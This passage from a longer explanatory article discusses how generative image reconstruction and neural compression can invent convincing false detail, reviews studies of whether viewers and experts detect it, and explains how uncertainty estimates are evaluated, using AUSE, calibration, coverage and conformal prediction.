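3. Viewers still read sharpness in the old way.

If all three are true, viewers will trust some pictures more than the data warrant. Some made-up numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that half of the pictures a person sees rest on good data. With older methods, 90% of those look sharp, and so do 10% of the pictures that rest on poor data. The share of sharp pictures with good data behind them is then

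0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

If a generative system makes every picture sharp, the share of sharp pictures that rest on good data falls to 50%, the same as before the person looked, so sharpness carries no information. A viewer who knows this loses a useful cue but makes no mistake, while one who does not still expects one sharp picture in ten to rest on poor data, when the real figure is one in two. The harm therefore depends on the third premise as much as on the technology.

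There is some experimental support for the idea that viewers use visible quality as a cue to credibility. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports that lowering the visual clarity of video clips reduced the credibility of the message from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. The share of viewers who thought that someone had digitally altered the clip rose from 14% to 74%. The drop in credibility is modest, and some viewers may have counted the loss of clarity itself as the alteration. In medical scans, known causes such as metal implants and patient movement leave streaks and shadows that doctors can often recognise as errors. According to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), false detail from AI is not as readily visible and can pass for real anatomy.

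Image compression provides the closest test of the whole argument. Ordinary JPEG compression discards fine detail, and if it discards too much, the picture shows blocks, blur and ghostly edges. Neural compression stores even less, and a network rebuilds the rest when someone opens the file. The compressed file is in effect a measurement, and the picture on the screen is a reconstruction. In *When the Codec Hallucinates*, Hofer and Böhme (2026) show a photograph of a Paris square that a neural method compressed to 0.17 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for an uncompressed colour image. People on the grass have disappeared from the rebuilt picture. Hofer and Böhme call a change of meaning like this a miscompression.

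In a laboratory study, 115 computer science students each saw twelve pairs of images, with the original on the left and a version that had supposedly passed through social media on the right. Six of these versions were miscompressions. In one, the number 8 engraved on a camera became a 6, and in another, an arrow-shaped traffic light became a round one. Three versions were JPEGs, two had gone through neural compression without a change of meaning, and one was identical to the original. Participants first said whether they could see a difference. If they could, they rated three statements about it on a six-point scale from "certainly not" to "certainly". This produced 1,131 ratings.

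The table shows the average shift in ratings, in steps on that scale, compared with the other kinds of image. The averages are adjusted for differences between scenes and between participants.

| Statement about the difference | Miscompressions | JPEGs |
|---|---|---|
| It could cause a misunderstanding | +0.98 | −1.03 |
| Someone edited the image on purpose | +0.99 | −1.11 |
| Uncontrolled distortion caused it | −0.71 | +0.79 |

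The design nearly guarantees the result in the first row, because Hofer and Böhme hand-picked miscompressions that changed the image's meaning. The other two rows are more informative. Participants recognised JPEG damage as the work of a machine but attributed miscompressions to a person. This fits the claim that older methods leave a recognisable mark and generative ones do not. It also suggests that a journalist who compares two versions of a photograph might accuse a colleague of tampering. Participants had little reason to suspect the software, since only 32% had heard of neural compression.

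The experiment does not show that people trust neural images too much. Nobody asked participants how far they would rely on the pictures, and they had the original beside each version and knew that the two might differ, which hardly ever happens in practice. Hofer and Böhme offer misplaced trust as an interpretation. Even with the originals for comparison, participants missed some changes. Only 64% noticed any difference when open window shades had become closed ones. When the red of a wind sock vanished in another pair, nearly everyone saw that the picture had changed, but on average they thought a misunderstanding unlikely. Hofer and Böhme suggest that participants mainly noticed the general blur or did not recognise the wind sock. A pilot, who uses a wind sock to judge the wind before landing, might have rated that change quite differently.

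### What viewers and experts detect

People are bad at telling generated images from real ones when they have no original for comparison. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) found that participants in an online test with portraits were 54% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers recruited mainly through personal and professional networks, so the participants probably knew more about AI than most people do.

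Intelligence analysts did better. Kamali and colleagues tested 32 analysts who worked for the US government in 2024, using equal numbers of real and AI-generated photographs of people and no time limit. The analysts were right 72% of the time. An expert then spent 30 minutes showing them typical flaws, such as malformed hands, garbled text and impossible reflections, and accuracy rose by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points, so the training mainly stopped analysts from suspecting real ones. The study is good evidence that people can learn to tell real photographs from generated ones, at least with the image generators of the time. But the fakes were wholly generated, and the training dealt with the kind of flaw that gave away the headless agent, so it would have helped less with a sound-looking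 roof.

*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four radiologists on 320 real chest X-rays showing disease and 1,280 generated ones. The radiologists recognized 92.4% of the real X-rays as real but caught only 45.0% of the generated ones. They caught 56.1% of those generated from a text description alone and 34.0% of those the generator made by adding disease to a real X-ray of a healthy person. The second type resembles a reconstruction with a false detail, since most of the anatomy comes from a real patient.

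Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the generated X-rays, based on real ones, that he or she had missed, each next to a real X-ray with the same disease. This time the radiologists picked out the generated image in 82% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual results for the two generators ranged from 61% to 98%. Having a real image for comparison evidently helps a great deal, but a hospital that uses AI to shorten scans does not normally have the longer scan to compare.

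Results for MRI are similar. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* describes a network that computes one type of MRI image from others. Two experienced neuroradiologists who tried to tell its images from real scans were right 49% and 52% of the time, and identified only 17% and 20% of the synthetic images. *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* reports that 16 radiologists rated real brain scans as only marginally more realistic than AI-generated ones.

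All of these experiments were about whether a whole picture was real, but a doctor needs to know whether a particular detail is. Pathologists normally stain a slice of tissue with dyes before they examine it. In virtual staining, a network instead generates an image of the stained slice from a microscope image of unstained tissue. In *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had three pathologists grade such images without seeing the real stain. Of 127 kidney images, 61 came from networks that the researchers had deliberately left poorly trained. The pathologists graded some of these as well stained even though cell nuclei were missing, while an automatic checker rejected all 61. In another example, from a lung transplant patient, a poorly trained network left out many of the immune cells that indicate organ rejection,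 but the image still looked well stained. A pathologist relying on it could have concluded that the body was accepting the lung.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pathologists, because Huang and colleagues asked them to score the quality of the staining, not to look for missing cells. Hospitals also would not knowingly use badly trained networks. But how the pathologists failed is still informative, because they were judging staining quality, which a good generator gets right.

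Other studies found that AI-sharpened images help readers. *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images* compared two AI reconstructions of brain scans, one of which also increased the resolution. Three readers looked for microbleeds, which are tiny old haemorrhages. Their average detection score, which takes account of false alarms and the reader's confidence, rose from 0.645 to 0.690 with the sharper version. The share of microbleeds each reader found rose by only two to five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* reports a similar benefit for tumours that had spread to the brain, some of which a reader missed on the ordinary AI image but found on the sharper one. These results do not contradict the others, because a method can help readers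 on average and still mislead them about particular patients. Doctors cannot tell from the average which patients those are.

The argument about jurors rests more on expert opinion than on measurement. Criminal Legal News warns that lawyers present AI-enhanced video to jurors as a clearer view of events when its clearest details may be invented. According to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), 20 experts have called for special training to help judges and jurors evaluate such footage. The results for analysts suggest that training could help with obvious flaws, but those for radiologists suggest that a real picture for comparison would help more.

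### How the caveats get lost

The person who makes a reconstruction may know that parts of it are guesses. Suppose an analyst runs a program on a coarse pixel of road and gets a sharp image of an empty road, along with a separate estimate that there is an 80% chance the road is empty. The analyst copies only the image into a briefing slide. A colleague crops it and adds the caption "road clear", and the crew receives the slide with a map reference and a unit's logo on it. Nobody has lied, but the crew can't tell from the slide that there was a 20% chance the road was not empty.

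*False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) had people rate AI-generated pictures of false claims, and found that they rated the pictures as highly credible visually when these imitated the layout of news pages, official documents and other trusted sources. The Idaho map didn't need to imitate a trusted source, because a government weather office had posted it. Ordinary signs of copying can also make a picture more credible. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) tested how well AI models detected AI-generated images made to look like different kinds of copies. The models caught fewer fakes when an image looked like a screenshot (down 11.1 percentage points), a cropped picture (10.3) or a photograph of a screen (6.5), because the blur and odd framing offered an innocent explanation for flaws. Images that looked like scans or faxes made the models more suspicious. People may react differently from these models,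 but they too may find a blurry screenshot of an invented detail more convincing than the sharp original.

Even an eyewitness may not be able to verify the image reliably. Hofer and Böhme cite an experiment in which looking at AI-enhanced images changed people's memories of a scene.

Computers lose caveats in a simpler way, because most programs that take an image as input have no place for information about which parts are guesses. Suppose a route planner receives ten reconstructed road pixels like the one in the example, each with an independent 80% chance of being empty. The program treats all ten as empty and reports a clear route. Although "empty" was the most probable answer for each pixel, the probability that all ten are empty is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

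Enhancing a blurry image of a face can make face recognition more or less accurate. A recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers and measures the distance between lists, with a smaller distance meaning a closer match. *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026) reports results from enhancing blurry security camera faces before comparing them. One face had wrongly matched person 32 at a distance of 0.93, but after enhancement it correctly matched person 108 at 0.76. The distance fell in all five examples shown, and three wrong matches became right ones. These examples show a real benefit but don't establish a success rate. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that enhancement methods that score better on image quality can distort a person's identity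 and make recognition worse. The distortion can also be systematic. Hofer and Böhme cite work in which neural compression often made African American faces look more Caucasian, while Caucasian faces largely kept their features.

The researchers who tested the security camera faces knew who each person was, so they could tell a corrected match from a new mistake. An investigator with an unknown suspect sees only the distance between the enhanced face and a face on file. A small distance means the two faces look alike, but it would be just as small if the enhancement had created the resemblance. The University of Colorado Boulder notes that people already use AI to match security camera footage with suspects, sometimes wrongly.

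## What an uncertainty estimate claims and how to test it

An uncertainty estimate is a statement about error that accompanies a reconstruction, such as "this pixel is right to within 10 units" or "there is a 20% chance of a vehicle here". It is often an uncertainty map, an image that shows how far off the reconstruction may be at each pixel or region. The analyst who copied only the picture of the empty road into a briefing slide left out such an estimate. How much that omission mattered to the crew depends on which errors the estimate accounted for and whether its numbers were right.

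### Where the errors come from

Sensor noise is one of four reasons the picture of the road can be wrong. The pixel may read 100 when the true average is 103, and a second reading would come out slightly different. Another reason is that the sensor never measured what the crew wants to know. Even a noiseless reading of the coarse pixel fits both an empty road and a road with a vehicle. The extreme case is a corner of a room that no camera photographed.

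The other two reasons come from training. One is too few images. A network that saw only twenty farm gates may have learned that a vehicle stands at one in ten of them, when the share in images of that kind is one in five. More images would correct this. The other is a prior that doesn't fit the place. A network may have learned the correct share from images of quiet countryside and then be run on a town after an earthquake. More images of quiet countryside would only narrow the uncertainty around a share that doesn't apply to the town.

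Lists of the sources of uncertainty vary with the technology. Klasson, Mereu and colleagues (2024), in *Sources of Uncertainty in 3D Scene Reconstruction*, name noise, parts of the scene that the photographs miss, moving objects such as people or vegetation, and errors in the camera positions. They warn that these sources are hard to tell apart in practice. With few or noisy photographs, a model may treat noise as a feature of the scene, and both problems look like the same smear in the finished picture.

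An uncertainty map may not distinguish poor photographs from missing ones. In a test on one outdoor scene, *Predictive Photometric Uncertainty in Gaussian Splatting for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) reports that the estimated uncertainty rose when the researchers blurred some of the photographs or added noise to them, and also when they removed photographs. A user who sees a high value on that map can't tell from it whether to take clearer photographs or to take more from other positions.

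### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Most of the literature sorts uncertainty into two kinds, and *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise and ambiguity in the observations, such as sensor noise, and collecting more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance about the right model, for example when the training set is small, and tends to shrink as the data grow.

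Uncertainty about unseen parts of a scene is hard to classify as aleatoric or epistemic, because the answer depends on which data one considers adding. A million more training images would leave the chance of a vehicle on the road at 20%, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But it also looks epistemic, because a single reading from a second sensor that covers only two of the cells would show whether a vehicle is there.

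*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the standard formula for epistemic uncertainty can disagree with the standard definition, which is the uncertainty that more training data would remove. Suppose a hidden coin decides what happens in place B, while all the training data come from place A, where the results are unrelated coin tosses. No amount of data from A helps to predict B, but one observation at B reveals the hidden coin. The formula measures how much knowing the hidden coin would help the prediction, so it counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, while the definition counts none of it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove.

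Young grants that most practitioners would reply that they don't take the definition so literally, and that "reducible" only meant reducible by some kind of data. But he points out that their software often sends uncertain cases back for more of the same data, which is wasted effort in this situation. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) keeps the two terms provided that researchers state which resource could reduce the uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) regards the split as contradictory and proposes a replacement. For reconstruction, stating the resource is the useful part, because "take another photograph" and "collect more training images" are very different instructions.

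The distinction also affects what uncertainty estimates detect. Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. In Young's experiment with a noisy version of the coin problem, the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats (a unit of information) throughout. The disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training because they all learned the same hedged answer. Ten well-trained averaging networks would likewise draw the same faint smudge on the road, and their perfect agreement would give no information about the vehicle.

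### Ranking, calibration and coverage

An uncertainty estimate can be good in three separate ways. It ranks errors correctly if pixels with larger stated uncertainties have larger errors. It is calibrated if stated and observed error rates agree, so that claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Its ranges have the stated coverage if, for example, its 95% ranges contain the true value in 95% of cases.

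Coverage concerns one confidence level, while a full check of calibration goes through many. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues describe such a check for estimates that give a whole probability distribution for each value. For a level p, such as 0.3, one finds the point below which each predicted distribution puts 30% of its probability, and counts the share p̂ of true values that fall below that point. The calibration error adds up the squared gaps over many levels, with weights w:

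CE = Σⱼ wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²

An estimate can have one of the three properties without the others. A program that reports a 20% chance of a vehicle on every road is calibrated if one road in five has a vehicle on it, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two roads. Coverage alone is easy to achieve, because a range from 0 to 255 contains the brightness of every pixel.

The same trade-off appears in real systems. In *Rendering-Aware Bayesian 3D Gaussian Splatting with Native Uncertainty and Adaptive Complexity Control*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2026) attached a probability distribution to the position and shape of each blob in a 3D scene, then estimated the uncertainty of the same pictures in two ways. When they drew blobs from the learned distributions, the nominal 95% ranges contained about 99.6% of the held-out pixels. When they jittered the blobs' positions instead, the ranges contained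 only 15.4%. Jittering was still better at ranking pixels by the size of their errors on all 13 scenes, but its ranges were far too narrow to show how far a given pixel might be off. It was also worse for deciding where to take another photograph. When Jia and colleagues used each estimate to choose 16 extra views, the final pictures scored 20.84 decibels on a standard measure of accuracy with the learned distributions and 20.44 with jittering.

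### The sparsification test

Sparsification is the usual test of whether an uncertainty estimate ranks pixels correctly by error. The tester removes the pixels with the highest stated uncertainty, a few at a time, and plots the average error of those that remain. If the ranking is good, the error falls quickly. The tester compares this curve with that of an "oracle", which removes the pixels with the largest true errors first and so gives the fastest possible fall. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) introduced the area between the two curves as a score, called the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE). A score of zero means the ranking performs as well as the oracle's.

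Four pixels have errors of 1, 2, 8 and 9. Estimate A gives them uncertainties of 10, 20, 80 and 90. Estimate B mixes up the first and third pixels, giving 80, 20, 10 and 90. The table shows the average error of the remaining pixels.

| Pixels left | Oracle | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

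Estimate A matches the oracle at every step, so its AUSE is zero. For estimate B, the gaps are 0, 0, 3.5 and 7, so its AUSE is their average, 2.6. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues divide AUSE by the overall error, here 5, which gives 0.53. This matters when comparing scenes because raw AUSE also grows with the size of the errors, as *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026) points out.

Estimate A gets a perfect score of zero even though every one of its uncertainties is ten times too large. A pilot who is told that a pixel may be off by 90, when it is off by 9, will soon ignore the map. Uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 would also score zero, though they are ten times too small, which is worse. *SA-ResGS* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which photograph of a scene to take next, reports lowering AUSE from 0.327 to 0.297 and calls this better calibration. AUSE can't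 show that, because multiplying every uncertainty by ten would not change the score.

An uncertainty estimate can rank errors well but get their sizes badly wrong, as in one study of river forecasts. In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) trained ten networks to predict the flow of 269 rivers in Western Canada and used the networks' disagreement as the uncertainty. The ranking was close to the oracle's, with an AUSE of 0.071. But the actual errors were about twice the stated spread at ordinary flows and four times at the highest predicted flows. Ranking the days by predicted flow alone did nearly as well, which means much of the good score came from the fact that big rivers in flood produce big errors.

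In 3D scenes, a method can do well on one of the two properties and badly on the other. Klasson and colleagues trained six methods on photographs from one side of each scene and tested them on views from the other side. An ensemble of Gaussian splatting models had the best calibration score of the six, 0.22, but the worst AUSE, 0.48. An ensemble of neural radiance fields had the best AUSE, 0.33, with a calibration score of 0.30.

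AUSE can also be poor when the uncertainty estimate is perfect. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues made artificial data with the same amount of noise everywhere and scored the true distribution that had generated them. The true distribution's AUSE was 0.59, although its calibration error was only 0.0003. When the noise is the same everywhere, nobody can rank the points by error in advance.

Their data with two possible answers for each input, like the empty road and the vehicle, gave the reverse result. An ensemble that described both answers with one bell curve had an AUSE of 0.0071, but its calibration error was more than ten times that of a rival model. This is probably because the bell curve was centered midway between the two answers, so the prediction was always wrong by about half the distance between them, and the ensemble ranked those distances almost perfectly.

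Unseen regions cause a further problem because a method can guess them correctly by luck. *Uncertainty-driven 3D Gaussian Splatting Active Mapping via Anisotropic Visibility Field* (2026) notes that radiance fields can get the depth of an unobserved region right by "plausible imagination". A method that marks such a region as certain then scores well, although no photograph supports that certainty. The paper proposes instead comparing the uncertainty map with a map of what the cameras saw. This is the better test for a robot exploring a building, because the robot should visit a room it has not seen even if its guess about the walls is right.

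### Scores that hide the bad cases

Suppose a program's ranges contain the true value for 95% of the easy pixels, which make up nine tenths of the image, and for 45% of the hard ones. The average coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The program's 90% ranges can hold for 90% of pixels overall and still miss more often than they hit on the gate, the wires and the edge of the road. This happens because the easy pixels, such as open fields and plain tarmac, raise the average. *UfM* (2026), a paper on a method for estimating uncertainty in depth, warns that overconfidence at some confidence levels can cancel underconfidence at others in a calibration score. A tester can guard against both problems by reporting coverage separately for the kinds of pixel that matter, if someone decides beforehand which those are.

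A score can also depend on the run. In one family of experiments by Jia and colleagues, their variant of Gaussian splatting had an AUSE of 0.248 on one indoor scene, compared with 0.013 for the standard method. That scene alone raised the variant's average over 13 scenes from 0.022 to 0.039. In the main benchmark, the variant scored about 0.0136 on the same scene in every run. Jia and colleagues concluded that the outlier was a "seed-sensitive proxy artifact", meaning that it came from the random starting values and the jittering estimate, and was not evidence against the learned distributions. The later runs support this conclusion, but Jia and colleagues used the same jittering estimate to compare all the methods in their benchmark, and anyone who had seen only the first result would have rejected the variant.

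### From pixels to a decision

Even a perfect uncertainty map may not answer the question that a decision maker has. In the road example, the vehicle cell has a mean brightness of 124. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean, is

√(0.8 × (100 − 124)² + 0.2 × (220 − 124)²) = 48

A map that shows a standard deviation of 48 in this cell is correct, but the pilot needs to know that there is a 20% chance of a vehicle, which can't be worked out from the mean and standard deviation. A cell with no vehicle that is equally likely to be 76 or 172, because a cloud may be casting a shadow, also has a mean of 124 and a standard deviation of 48. Converting the 48 into a range is worse, because the usual 95% range for a bell curve runs from 30 to 218, and the vehicle, at 220, lies just outside it.

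The map also doesn't show how the cells vary together. The other three cells each have a standard deviation of 16, but all three are dark exactly when the vehicle is present. Checking whether anything blocks the landing area means looking at all four cells together in whole scenes, for example by counting how many posterior samples contain a vehicle.

The crew can use the probability of a vehicle on the road to compare the expected losses of landing and diverting. Suppose hitting a vehicle has a loss of 20, diverting to another site has a loss of 1, and landing on a clear road has no loss. If the chance of a vehicle is 0.2, the expected loss of landing is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the crew should divert, although the road is probably empty. Landing is the better choice only if the chance of a vehicle is below 1 in 20. A picture of the most probable scene, an empty road, would have led the crew to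 land.

### When the prior does not fit

The 20% came entirely from the training images. Suppose a disaster has struck and abandoned vehicles now block 60% of such places. The program still reports 20%, because the pixel contains no information about the change. It was calibrated on held-out images from before the disaster, so its estimate is now wrong and it gives no sign of the error. The crew is lucky that the error doesn't change the right choice here. Diverting was already better at 20%, and the true expected loss from landing is 12.

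On another road the error changes the decision. Say the image there shows enough tarmac for the program to put the chance of a vehicle at 2%. Landing has an expected cost of 0.4, so the crew lands. If the disaster changed only the overall share of blocked roads, from 20% to 60%, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a vehicle by six:

(0.6 / 0.4) / (0.2 / 0.8) = 6

The 2% becomes about 11%, the expected loss rises to 2.2, and the crew should divert. This correction is easy once somebody knows the new share. It doesn't help with things absent from the training images, such as a road under rubble.

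The program's own signals do not reliably warn of large errors. When Gallant and Wilson looked at the 603 cases in which a river rose above its highest level in the training record, the errors were 18 times the stated spread. This is partly due to their choice of cases, since record flows tend to fall on days when the forecast was too low, and gauges are less accurate in extreme floods. But the ratio of error to spread grew steadily as flows became rarer, so multiplying the ranges by a fixed number would not correct them.

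Agreement between different clues doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *METRIC-GS* (2026) estimates the real-world size of a 3D scene from several such clues and rejects them when they conflict. In the 28 scenes that passed this check, neither of two measures of agreement predicted the error, because in some scenes the clues agreed on the wrong size. A wrong forward model can cause similar failures. In *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity*, a ranking that had followed the oracle closely moved towards random order when the assumed physics was badly off.

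Checking against the real place is more reliable, and a small check can be enough. If the crew or people on the ground find vehicles at six of ten sites that the program gave a 20% chance of having one, the 20% is almost certainly wrong. If it were right and the sites were independent, six or more would have vehicles less than 1% of the time.

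## Estimating uncertainty in reconstructed images

Simple arithmetic gave the 20% chance of a vehicle on the road because only two realistic scenes fitted the pixel. For a real image, there are far too many possible scenes to list. Engineers therefore estimate the uncertainty indirectly, using methods that all rely on information from outside the measurement, such as a prior or a set of examples with known answers.

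### Drawing many reconstructions

Generative systems offer the most direct method. The user runs the program several times on the same measurement, starting from different random noise each time, and each run produces a new posterior sample. A map of each pixel's standard deviation across the samples shows where they differ. To estimate the chance that a vehicle is present, the helicopter crew should instead count the samples that contain one. The method needs no extra training and no ground truth.

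Sampling needs enough draws to reveal unlikely objects. When the chance of a vehicle is 20%, five draws all show an empty road 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time, and twenty draws do so 0.8²⁰ = 1% of the time. In the earlier example, landing was the better choice when the chance of a vehicle was below 5%. At 5%, twenty draws all show an empty road 36% of the time, so twenty empty roads are weak evidence in favour of landing. It takes 59 draws to bring that 36% below 5%.

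Each draw requires a full run of the generator. *InfScene-SR* (Sun, Que and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model with 2,000 steps to sharpen an aerial scene of 21 million pixels. One draw took about nine hours on a single graphics processor, so twenty would take more than a week. Samplers with fewer steps would shorten this.

All the draws also share one prior, which a pretrained model supplies in the diffusion solvers that *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) describes. More draws therefore give a more exact picture of what that model assumes. If its training images contained no vehicles, a thousand draws would all show empty roads. *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) acknowledges that the samplers in its experiments target only aleatoric uncertainty, so they leave out uncertainty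 about the model itself. *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\*, under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors* (Feng, Bouman and Freeman, 2024) points out that most methods of this type do not draw from the exact posterior. The share of draws with a vehicle can therefore be wrong even when the prior is right.

### Ensembles and dropout

Comparing an ensemble of separately trained models reveals some of the uncertainty about the model. Suppose a hundred training images show spots like the one by the farm gate. By chance, the share of them with a vehicle will typically be off from the true share by about four percentage points, and generators trained on different images will differ by similar amounts in how often they draw a vehicle. This method works for generators but not for averaging networks, which would all draw the same smudge, as in the earlier example.

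Feng and colleagues, who reconstruct pictures of a black hole, ran a small experiment to test how much the choice of training images affects reconstructions. They split 100,000 simulated black-hole images into two halves and trained one diffusion model on each half and a third on the full set. They then gave all three models the same simulated measurements of four ring-shaped objects. The average reconstructions were generally very similar, and the error bars on the rings' features usually overlapped, although one model placed some of the rings off-centre. The choice of training images from this set therefore mattered little. But all three models learned from the same simulations, so their agreement is not evidence that real black holes look like simulated ones.

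Dropout can be used instead of training several networks, and it takes less computation. During training, it sets a random part of a network's internal values to zero at each step, so the network depends less on any one of them. If dropout stays on after training, the same input gives a slightly different output on each pass. *SU-ESRGAN* (Ramkumar, 2025) applied this to satellite super-resolution with a network that enlarges images fourfold. It used a 20% dropout rate in a layer near the start of the network, made 20 passes per image, and computed each pixel's mean and standard deviation.

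The resulting maps were brightest around fine detail, which is plausible, but Ramkumar did not compare them with the real errors, so the study does not show whether the maps rank errors correctly or get their size right. The spread also depends on the dropout rate. At a rate of zero, all the passes would be identical, and a higher rate would generally spread them further apart. The spread measures how sensitive the network is to losing some of its values, not how many scenes fit the measurement.

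### Ranges calibrated on known answers

Conformal prediction can start from a poor uncertainty estimate. It measures how wrong a program has been on examples with known answers and sets its ranges accordingly. The popular version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly a prediction misses, such as the error divided by the program's own rough estimate of its uncertainty.
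2. Compute the score on held-out examples, which played no part in training and have known ground truth.
3. Sort the scores and take a quantile. With 19 examples and a target of 90%, this is the 18th smallest score.
4. For a new measurement, give the range of all values whose score would be no larger than that quantile.

If the new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest 18 in 90% of cases. This holds for any network and any shape of error, but it doesn't ensure that the ranges are useful. *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (2025) notes that infinitely many regions satisfy the same guarantee, and that only a carefully designed score gives compact ones.

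In the road example, the guarantee holds at targets of both 90% and 75%, but only the 90% range includes the vehicle. The averaging network always gives 124 for the vehicle cell, so its plain error, used here as the score, is 24 when the road is empty and 96 when the vehicle is there. With many held-out examples and a target of 90%, the quantile is 96, so the range runs from 28 to 220 and just includes the vehicle, which the bell-curve range of 30 to 218 just missed. With a target of 75%, the quantile drops to 24 and the range runs from 100 to 148. The guarantee holds because this range is right whenever the road is empty, which is 80% of the time, but the range excludes the vehicle every time there is one.

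Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, extended this approach to whole images. Their network outputs a value for each pixel and two rough widths, one for the distance below and one for the distance above. A single factor λ multiplies all the widths. The program starts with a very large λ and shrinks it step by step, stopping before the share of pixels outside their ranges on the held-out images, plus a safety margin, exceeds the allowed share α. The simplest margin is

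√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of held-out images and δ is the accepted risk that, by bad luck, they were unrepresentative. Angelopoulos and colleagues set both α and δ to 10%. For their 3,474 held-out knee MRI images this margin is 1.8 percentage points, so the ranges could miss at most 8.2% of the pixels in them. In another experiment they had only 100 held-out images of blood cells. There the margin would be 10.7 points, more than the whole allowance, and they used tighter formulas.

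They compared four ways of learning the rough widths. The best was quantile regression, which trains the network to predict, for example, the 5th and 95th percentiles of each pixel's value. In a test on microscope images of a fly's brain, they kept only every fourth pixel in each direction and had the network restore the rest. The ranges shrank to zero width at the kept pixels, whose values were already in the input.

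The guarantee covers only the average share of pixels, and that average can hide misses on the hardest ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also compared the miss rates of pixels with narrow and wide ranges. In the fly brain images, the rates were roughly equal.

Giannakopoulos and colleagues computed similar ranges for accelerated MRI. In their examples, the regions of high uncertainty overlapped with real lesions. But their program calculates the ranges from the finished reconstruction, and they warn that the ranges are unreliable if the network is confidently wrong. For example, if a network left a vehicle out of a clean picture of a road, nothing in the picture would indicate that one might be missing.

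### From pixels to regions and findings

A pilot or a doctor cares about a particular object more than about the average pixel, and newer methods try to move the guarantee there. Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, divide a generated image into a trusted region and the rest. Their program scores each pixel by how much repeated draws vary around it and trusts the pixels that score below a threshold t. To set t, it finds the worst error inside the trusted region of each of n held-out images and takes the largest t for which

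(sum of the n worst errors + 3) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The 3 is the largest possible error on their scale and is used in place of the new image's error, which is unknown. With α = 0.1, the formula requires at least 29 held-out images even if the program makes no errors on them. The worst error in the trusted region of a new image is then at most α on average.

The error can be anything measurable on the held-out images. In one version, people mark where the generated image differs from the real one, and each marked pixel counts as an error of 1. The worst error is then 1 if the trusted region contains any marked pixel and 0 otherwise. Adame and colleagues give an example with α = 0.187, which means that at most 18.7% of images, on average, will have a difference inside the trusted region that a person would mark. This is close to what a user wants to know, but in their examples it left a large part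 of the image untrusted. A more lenient measure, which compares blurred colours, made the untrusted part smaller.

Held-out images are hard to keep separate from the training data of large commercial generators, which may have been trained on much of the internet. Adame and colleagues prove that leaked images weaken the guarantee only in proportion. If 100 of 400 held-out images were in the training set, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.133.

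*Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution* (2026), on images from cameras inside the body, objects that an earlier method, which also limits the maximum error per image, produces masks that cover almost the entire picture. The paper proposes limiting the share of failures that the mask misses. The user decides how large an error counts as a failure, and the mask then catches, for example, 90% of the failed pixels on average. But the other 10% could all be in one place. If 900 failed pixels are in the background and 100 make up a polyp, a mask that misses the whole polyp still meets the target.

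*CUTE-MRI* (2025) gives a conformal range for one quantity computed from the scan, and the scanner can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough. A single range fits a medical question better than thousands of pixel ranges do. However, scans that stop early have unusually narrow ranges, so ranges that contain the true value for 90% of all scans at a given stage need not do so for 90% of those that stop there.

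*Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems* sets a limit on the quality score the whole image would receive if it were compared with the unknown true image. Given what Kim and colleagues found about such scores, a good score would not rule out a false lesion.

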